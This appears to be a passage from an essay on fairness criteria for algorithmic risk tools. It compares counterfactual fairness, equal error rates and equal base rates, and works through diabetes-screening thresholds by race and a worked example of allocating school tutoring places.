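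Nilforoshan and colleagues would prefer that institutions choose policies by their expected outcomes and include any preference for diversity in the value they maximise. They acknowledge that this requires estimates of the effects of decisions and a way to learn what people prefer. It also requires trust in whoever sets λ, the weight on diversity. Courts can more easily check whether error rates are equal, which may be partly why legislators like that standard. A 2019 Idaho bill that never passed would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

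Silva makes another possible reply while defending counterfactual fairness against a different paper. Silva separates predictions from decisions, so a college could use constrained predictions and still reserve places for students from particular backgrounds. This distinction matters because Nilforoshan and colleagues found that applying counterfactual fairness directly to decisions forced the college in their example to admit everyone with the same probability. Similarly, Mishler and colleagues' correction equalises the error rates of a tool's flags, but a hotline worker can still consider other information. The theorem applies most directly where the decision follows the tool.

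None of these results is about base rates in data. A decision about whom to treat can't change anyone's outcome without treatment (Y0), so counterfactual parity isn't a constraint on such decisions. A school could choose whom to tutor so that observed failure rates were equal, but the theorem doesn't cover that constraint either.

### Groups with different needs

Coston and colleagues concede that equal base rates may not suit groups with different needs, which leaves open what to aim for instead. One of their suggestions is equal error rates, but the objection above applies to these, so they need a separate defence.

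Diabetes screening illustrates the problem with equalising base rates when needs differ. A blood test doesn't affect whether someone has diabetes, so this is a pure prediction setting, with only one base rate to consider. Using survey data on about 15,000 US adults, Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes. A test is worthwhile when:

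risk × benefit of early treatment > cost of the test

If the benefit of detecting a case is 50 times the cost of a test, for example, people with a risk above 2% should be tested. Medical researchers have recommended a threshold of 1.5%, which means screening 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of both groups, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white Americans would have one they didn't need. Doctors can test as many people as they like, so one person's missed test doesn't benefit anyone else.

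Reweighing the data would have a similar but smaller effect. Suppose a developer has equal numbers from both groups and weights the records so that each group has a diabetes rate of 10%. The log-odds formula for logistic regression then implies that a predicted risk of 1.5% corresponds to a true risk of about 1.7% for Asian Americans and 1.3% for white Americans. Doctors who used 1.5% as a single threshold would unknowingly apply a different true-risk threshold to each group.

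Removing race from the model causes a larger error. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that a 1.5% threshold then corresponds to an actual risk of about 3% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. They accept that the social or legal benefits of leaving race out can sometimes outweigh this error. They worry, among other things, that separate risk estimates may encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races.

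The choice is harder when treatment is scarce and changes the outcome. In the earlier school example, 400 of the 1,000 students in group X and 240 of the 1,000 in group Y would fail without a tutor. The school has 300 tutoring places and gives them only to these students, and 80% of those tutored pass.

| What the school equalises | Places in X / Y | Chance of a tutor if in need, X / Y | Observed failure rate, X / Y |
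|---|---|---|---|
| Number of places | 150 / 150 | 37.5% / 62.5% | 28% / 12% |
| Chance of a tutor for students in need | about 188 / 112 | 47% / 47% | 25% / 15% |
| Failure rate | 250 / 50 | 62.5% / 21% | 20% / 20% |

Each option prevents 240 failures, so a school that cared only about the total would have no reason to prefer one. If every student in need has an equal claim to a tutor, the school should equalise their chances of getting one. Someone who thinks the school owes more to group X, perhaps because worse teaching in earlier years caused its greater need, could defend equal failure rates. On that view, observational parity is a coherent aim for allocating help, even though equal exam results are a poor guide to need.

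That aim would lead to more failures overall if tutoring worked less well in group X. If tutoring succeeded with only 40% of students there, every ten places the school moved from group Y to group X would mean four more failures.

None of the three options changes the failure rates the groups would have without tutoring, which stay at 40% and 24%, but measuring that gap is still useful. If the school ended tutoring, failure would double in group X but rise by only 4 percentage points in group Y. An administrator who saw only that 20% of each group had failed might wrongly expect ending tutoring to harm both groups equally. Observed rates can also hide progress. If better teaching reduced the number in need in group X from 400 to 300, and the school then gave that group half as many tutors, its failure rate would stay at 20%.

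A measured gap between groups doesn't show that one is inherently less able or more dangerous. In Imai and Jiang's causal model of crime, differences between racial groups come from history, parents' circumstances and people's own experiences. Imai and Jiang warn against adjusting for such factors carelessly, because a factor closely tied to race can become a way to discriminate.

Discrimination can raise a group's risk. For example, a business owner may be more likely to default on a loan because local customers are prejudiced. The bank could refuse the loan and say it was protecting the applicant from debt. Silva suggests sharing the risk instead, for example through government or charity funds that cover part of the loss. Similarly, a demanding university course could admit students from disadvantaged backgrounds and offer those who struggle a quick transfer to a more suitable one. Both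 proposals leave the estimate of risk unchanged but reduce what the person loses if things go badly.
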